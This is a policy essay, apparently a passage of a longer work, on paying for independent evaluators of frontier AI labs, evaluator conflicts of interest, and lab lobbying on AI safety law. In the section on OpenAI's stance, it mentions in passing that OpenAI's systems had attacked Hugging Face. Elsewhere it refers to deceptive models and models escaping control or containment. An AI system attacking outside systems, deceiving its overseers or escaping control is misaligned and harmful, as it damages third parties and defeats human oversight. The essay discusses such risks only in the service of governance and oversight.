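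Apollo started out on philanthropic grants, but it also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so a developer it examines might one day be a customer. Goodfire is a business, and according to Mowshowitz, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day want OpenAI to buy it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

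### The case against the evaluators

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies the funding of AI evaluation, thinks it is not nearly enough for evaluators to refuse payment from the lab they are examining. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter in November on how embedded evaluators should work. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund many of the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic organisation in the same network.

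Bak-Coleman applies the standard in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of any conflict. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity funded by their shareholders paid for the environmental inspectors. He expects evaluators to reply that the donors have given up their shares or that former lab employees have sold theirs. He answers that individual motives are irrelevant because the public has to be able to trust the whole arrangement.

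METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job.

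Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

The evaluators have partly conceded these points. In June, before Gyges's article appeared, METR warned that its work was not oversight the public could rely on. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of transparency and accountability. METR also defended its cooperation with OpenAI, arguing that evaluators and labs need to work out how such assessments can function before anyone makes them formal. That defence is reasonable for a pilot, but it gets weaker each year the pilots continue.

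The critics are right about social ties, but avoiding them at present would rule out many qualified evaluators. Only a few hundred people may have the skills to judge whether a training run has produced a deceptive model, and many of them learned those skills at AI companies or among people who work there. An evaluator without such ties might be independent but miss the deception. It seems better to disclose the ties, keep some people off particular assessments, and have a second team with different connections check the work. OpenAI's protocol at least covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

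Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which is a separate problem from depending on them for money. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but if it fell out with the company, it could lose its access and with it the work that gives it influence. A reform that only changes who pays would not remove that pressure.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Other industries have learned more about what happens when companies pay their own evaluators. Rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard & Poor's.

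*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. When only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came from bonds where the agency had most to gain by being generous, either because it could expect large fees or because the borrower was weak.

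This is stronger evidence than the 2008 financial crisis, which people cite more often. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. But the agencies also relied on poor models of the housing market, so some of those ratings might have been just as wrong if investors had paid for them.

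A rating agency has thousands of clients, each of which provides a small part of its income, while an evaluator of frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen possible clients. If being paid by issuers could shift ratings at Standard & Poor's, an AI evaluator that relied on fees from one or two labs would probably be under more pressure.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Large polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories over two years.

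In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then revisited some of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, but 59 percent did according to the researchers' own measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited factories under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors do not fully explain the result. The factories also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21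 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone. Random assignment kept factories from rewarding a friendly auditor with next year's contract, and the repeat measurements could catch an auditor who lied for any other reason.

AI evaluators could adopt the pool fairly easily, but checking their findings would be much harder. With smoke, a second engineer can repeat the measurement to see whether it exceeds the limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Two honest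 teams might disagree about the same evidence, so an evaluator that depends on the developer could more easily favour it, perhaps without noticing, and others would be less likely to catch the bias.

Random assignment would also be difficult while so few organisations can do the work. A team may need weeks to learn a company's systems, and METR, Apollo and Goodfire look for different things. A funding body could still choose the evaluator for each task instead of the lab. It could also have a second team reassess a sample of the evidence, including what the lab redacted from the public version.

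### Four ways to pay

Suppose a thorough examination costs $10 million a year for each of our three labs, or $30 million in total. As in the earlier example, A has annual revenue of $30 billion, B $60 billion and C $10 billion. A levy of 0.03 percent of revenue would raise exactly $30 million.

| Arrangement | A pays | B pays | C pays | Who chooses the evaluators | What C can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
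| Direct payment | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | Each lab | Paying and being examined |
| Voluntary pool | $15 million | $15 million | $0 | The pool's managers | Paying and, if it refuses access, being examined |
| Compulsory levy | $9 million | $18 million | $3 million | A public or independent body | Being examined, unless the law also requires access |
| Public funding | Through general taxes | Through general taxes | Through general taxes | A public body | Any special charge, and being examined unless the law requires access |

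Direct payment can start immediately, which is why Anthropic and Accenture are using it. But the lab chooses its evaluator and can choose another the next year, which is the weakness that the bond and pollution studies found. Labs can reduce this problem by signing multi-year contracts that they can't end early. Direct payment doesn't address C, which hires no evaluators.

If A and B pay into a voluntary pool and let its managers choose the evaluators, they can no longer reward a lenient one. But they can still threaten to leave. If A supplies half the money and can withdraw at a month's notice, the managers have good reason to keep A happy. A long commitment helps here, as it does for research grants. The labs' own association, which manages the AI Safety Fund, would be a poor choice to run a pool that funds inspections of the labs.

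A and B each pay their fair share of $10 million into the pool, plus $5 million to cover C. On the slack-taking view, they may owe the extra money if examining C would protect people. They also have a selfish reason to pay it, since an accident at C could damage all three. But C can refuse to give the evaluators access to its systems, in which case A and B can only pay for tests of whatever C sells or releases to the public.

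With a levy, A can't punish an evaluator by withholding money, and C can't keep its $3 million. A levy also comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, where the law already required every large polluter to be audited. A levy on training compute would cover a lab that spends billions on dangerous models before selling anything, which a levy on revenue would miss. A developer might move its work abroad, but a government could apply the levy to any company that sells AI to its residents.

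Public funding makes evaluators most independent of the labs, but the public then pays for a danger that companies created, as it does with other safety goods. Publicly funded evaluators are also exposed to budget cuts and to governments that want their national companies to look good, and they are not guaranteed access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's government-funded AI Security Institute could not properly check the final version of the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

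### Examining a rival that refuses

C avoids both direct payment and the voluntary pool. It can't easily avoid paying a levy, but only a legal right of entry would get evaluators into a company that doesn't want them, no matter who pays.

Car safety testing offers a partial solution to this problem. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers do not have to take part, but many do because a strong rating helps sell cars. Euro NCAP can also buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it without the manufacturer's approval, so a company that does not take part may still get a rating.

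A pooled fund could test C's released models in the same way, through an ordinary customer account. If C's scores were bad enough to put off customers, C might prefer to let evaluators in and explain itself. This testing would not cover models that C uses only internally, or show how C trained the ones it sells. Embedded evaluators are meant to fill those gaps.

Until a government imposes a levy or grants evaluators a right of entry, a careful lab should pay for outside scrutiny but give up control over who receives the money. It could do this by making a long-term commitment to an independently managed pool. The lab should also guarantee access for a fixed period and let evaluators describe every restriction on their work, as METR and Apollo can now do. Anthropic or OpenAI would give up almost nothing by guaranteeing access if they mean to keep the evaluators anyway, and the guarantee would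 address Gyges's objection better than any change in funding.

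## Whether rivals' neglect creates a duty to lobby for rules

A and B can publish research that C neglects and pay for tests of whatever C sells. They cannot make C contribute or give outsiders access, but a government can.

People who disagree about taking up slack therefore have a reason to agree about law. On the fair-share view, a law that makes C supply its 20 units is better than having A and B supply them, because each lab then supplies what it owes. People who worry about free riding favor such a law because C can no longer respond to A's generosity by giving less. Defenders of slack-taking can support it too, since they mainly want somebody to supply the missing units. Caney's six responses also include changing incentives so that fewer agents default.

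C's neglect helps to create a duty to lobby for rules. If every lab willingly did its share, there would be much less need to compel them. A has the money, knowledge and access to legislators to do something about C's default. Political support is also a safety good, so what A spends on lobbying can count towards its 20 units. A supporter of the fair-share view can therefore ask A to lobby without asking for more than its share.

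### What a law is worth to each lab

At the invented prices, a law that made C supply its 20 units would turn A's and B's annual losses of $4 million each into gains of $4 million each. The law would be worth $8 million a year to each of them and would leave C $12 million worse off.

A and B together could outspend C. But B gets its $8 million whether or not it helps pay for the campaign, so lobbying has its own free-rider problem. If B leaves the campaign to A, C has more at stake than A, its only opponent.

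Suppose that A and B have $20 million to spend beyond their shares. They could buy the 20 units that C neglected this year, or they could campaign for a law that would make C supply 20 units a year for the next five years, 100 in all. The campaign does more good on average if it raises the law's chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points. If the law takes two years to pass, it covers only three of the five years, and the campaign has to raise the chance by more than 33 points.

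A lab should therefore put its extra effort into lobbying first when a good law could pass and the lab's support might decide whether it does. The effort should go elsewhere if the danger could arrive before the law. Laws also can't guarantee some kinds of work. Legislators can make C pay a levy or submit to tests, but they can't make its researchers discover a way to detect deception.

### Why a lab cannot wait for the law

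Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI to become vastly more powerful in that time.

The record in Washington supports him. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any federal bill will still need the president's signature (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*).

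States have moved faster. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. These laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do, so even successful lobbying left most of the shared safety work undone. A lab that stopped supplying safety goods while it waited for legislation would leave the public without the goods or the legislation.

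### State bills and political money

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed it, and Google and Meta sent objections to its author. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, the month it became law. In August, OpenAI had written to the governor asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had joined the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, lobbied against the bill. Amodei says, in the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically dangerous and argued for a stronger version than the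 one that passed.

Companies and their executives have also put money into politics. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit run by Republican and Democratic strategists. The group wants AI companies to be more open about their models and opposes federal laws that override state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. The gift is about twice what the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its donors.

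The other side started with far more money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025 with over $100 million in pledges from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It favours a single national framework and campaigns against politicians who back stricter state laws. Brockman gave as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI, though voters may not notice the difference. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees.

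### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals written mainly for the US government. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator. Fines would rise with global revenue.

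The company then turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The bill would allow a model to be blocked if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Court orders could halt a model for 45 days (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026).

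*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how hard it would be to get such an order. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin points out that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

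The draft was weaker than the framework in several places, and the essay that Amodei published in November went further than either:

| | June framework | Leaked draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies evaluators | Government might license and rate them, and assign them at random | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Government agencies do the tests or license others to do them |
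| How government stops a model | Several options, including a temporary block that courts then review | Commerce must first persuade a court that the danger is imminent | Government can block a release or a training run |
| What happens to state laws | Congress overrides them only if federal rules match or exceed the framework's strongest measures | Congress overrides state laws on frontier AI, with exceptions | States stay free to go further in most areas |

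The first row is the most telling. In June, Anthropic warned that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and it suggested assigning evaluators at random to prevent this. The draft would have let labs pay their own evaluators, yet it did not include random assignment.

Hashim also judges Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national standards for audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers. But Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

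Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the damage threshold came from California law, that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't limit state or federal regulation. He promised to revise the language on state laws.

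Anthropic's fear of abuse is understandable because, as Mowshowitz notes, the government has already acted against one of the company's models, Fable 5, without any formal procedure. But Mowshowitz also argues that when a mistake could be irreversible, the government has to be able to stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's own framework had listed a version of this, a temporary block that lapses unless a court upholds it, so the company knew of a way to guard against abuse without making it so hard to act in an emergency.

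### Where OpenAI and Google stand

OpenAI's position has changed considerably since its letter about SB 53. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and tests that a model must pass before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Days later OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company could support the part of the FRONTIER Act that would send independent verification organisations into the labs, according to the Chinese news site 金融界 in *OpenAI支持美众议院两党AI安全提案关键条款* (2026). He had met one of the bill's sponsors the day before to say so.

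That is support for one provision that would bind OpenAI, though not necessarily for the whole bill. Brockman and Altman's 30 November essay proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Parekh observes that it named no role for government and no means of enforcement. He also reports that OpenAI disclosed a pause in training its most capable models that September.

Amodei welcomes that other companies have come to share positions Anthropic already held. Anthropic's example may have helped, but OpenAI asked for rules after a summer in which its own systems had attacked Hugging Face, and a company in that position has other reasons to want them.

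Google has also long favoured national rules over state ones. In March 2025 it asked the US government to override state laws on frontier models, and argued that the businesses deploying a model are often better placed than its developer to manage the risks of particular uses. That July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the European Union's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. Google warned when signing that Europe's rules could slow the technology there. In September 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

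A single national standard can be a reasonable aim, since fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, but it matters what the states get in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress replaces a state law with a weaker one, C has to do less than before.

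### The White House accord

Mascellino lists four layers of control that the accord asks companies training frontier models to set up. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

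Those meetings could produce a safety good if the standards are sound and the companies publish them. The rest of the accord concerns a company's own models. The accord has no legal force for now, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord got Meta and xAI to promise outside audits, but it sets no penalty for breaking that promise. C could therefore sign, change little and still look careful, much as some chemical companies did under Responsible Care.

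### The November proposals and Anthropic's own steps

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation. Labs would assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell, and government would ensure independent testing and auditing. Evaluators would work inside every lab. A speed limit would keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow. Finally, an agency could stop a model that reached a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh says the powers over training come close to a licence to train.

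Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. Its delay of at least six weeks in training its next model has already helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

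Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

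Amodei replies in effect that even a short delay puts a lab at a significant disadvantage. In the essay, which Lotz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, only a law can close the gap between 14 days and 60, because Anthropic could accept a longer wait once its rivals had to wait too.

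### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking it.

A company can benefit by pushing for rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Suppose compliance costs every lab $10 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a lab that earns $30 billion, but 2 percent for one that earns $500 million. Anthropic answers that its proposals cover only the largest developers, and its thresholds do exempt most start-ups. They would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, so the framework suggests later adding a test based on a model's abilities.

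A company can also benefit from weak rules that keep out stronger ones. Critics of the leaked draft were concerned about this because the draft would have overridden state laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules. This form of capture is harder to spot because the company appears to be asking for regulation.

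A lab's gain from a rule does not by itself show regulatory capture. A careful lab nearly always gains when the law makes its rivals do their share. A gained $8 million from the law that bound C, and the public gained too. If legislators rejected every rule that helped its supporters, C could go on contributing nothing.

### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' claims, thinks AI companies should not set the terms of their own regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but says they come second to Anthropic's commercial aims, since they did not lead the company to delay selling its shares. He argues that Anthropic gains an advantage by asking the government to require what it already does, and that it will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He prefers stronger enforcement by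 existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Without government penalties, he expects outside monitors to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

Karpf wrote this in September, a month before the leak. The draft bill fits his prediction well, because it was weaker than what Anthropic had proposed in June. The November essay fits it less well, since a licence to train would restrict the company with the strongest models at least as much as any other. In claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, Karpf also overlooks the June framework, in which Anthropic asked for a government agency with enforcement powers.

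Companies should not write the rules, but labs know things that legislators need, such as how long a proper test takes and which safeguards fail. A lab can testify to these facts and publish the evidence while leaving the drafting to others. If careful labs stayed out of politics altogether, legislators would still hear from the labs that want no rules.

### The cost to democracy

Even lobbying for a good law can do harm. A company that spends $20 million on politics buys influence that almost no citizen has. Anthropic disclosed its gift to a nonprofit, but nonprofits of this type can generally spend on politics without naming their donors.

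Anthropic defends its gift to Public First Action by citing a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The poll shows that the public wants more regulation, but not that it wants Anthropic's version. Public First Action also campaigns for limits on exports of AI chips, a policy that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The policy may be wise, but people can support stricter safety rules without supporting export limits.

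The stronger defence is that the other side is already spending. If A withdrew alone, only C's allies would be funding election campaigns. But much of this money cancels out, so A could offer to stop if its opponents stopped too. An agreement to stop paying for political advertisements would save both sides money and deprive the public of very little, whereas withholding safety research until C contributes puts the public at risk while the labs bargain.

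### Lobbying that survives these objections

A lab is most believable when it backs a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals. In the earlier example of three unequal labs, A owed 30 of the 60 units if the law divided the burden by risk created, 18 if by revenue and 6 if by money to spare. Legislators would have good reason to discount A's advice if A argued for dividing the burden by money to spare, but they could be fairly sure it wasn't just trying to save money if it argued for dividing by risk.

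By this standard, some of what Anthropic supports looks credible. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei says AI companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with every regulation. The framework would also bar companies from punishing employees who report dangers. A leading lab has more to lose from both rules than a company with few customers and staff.

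The test can still mislead. A lab risks little by endorsing a strict law that has no chance of passing, so its support means more when the vote is close and the lab spends money or political goodwill on it. A law might also seriously hurt the lab that backed it and protect nobody.

Openness would help with both problems. Anthropic promised changes within days of the leak because outsiders could finally read the text and object to it. A lab that published every draft it gave to legislators would get that criticism before the draft had shaped anyone's thinking. It could go further and support a bill that somebody else wrote, such as the FRONTIER Act, while publicly asking legislators to tighten the parts that would bind it.
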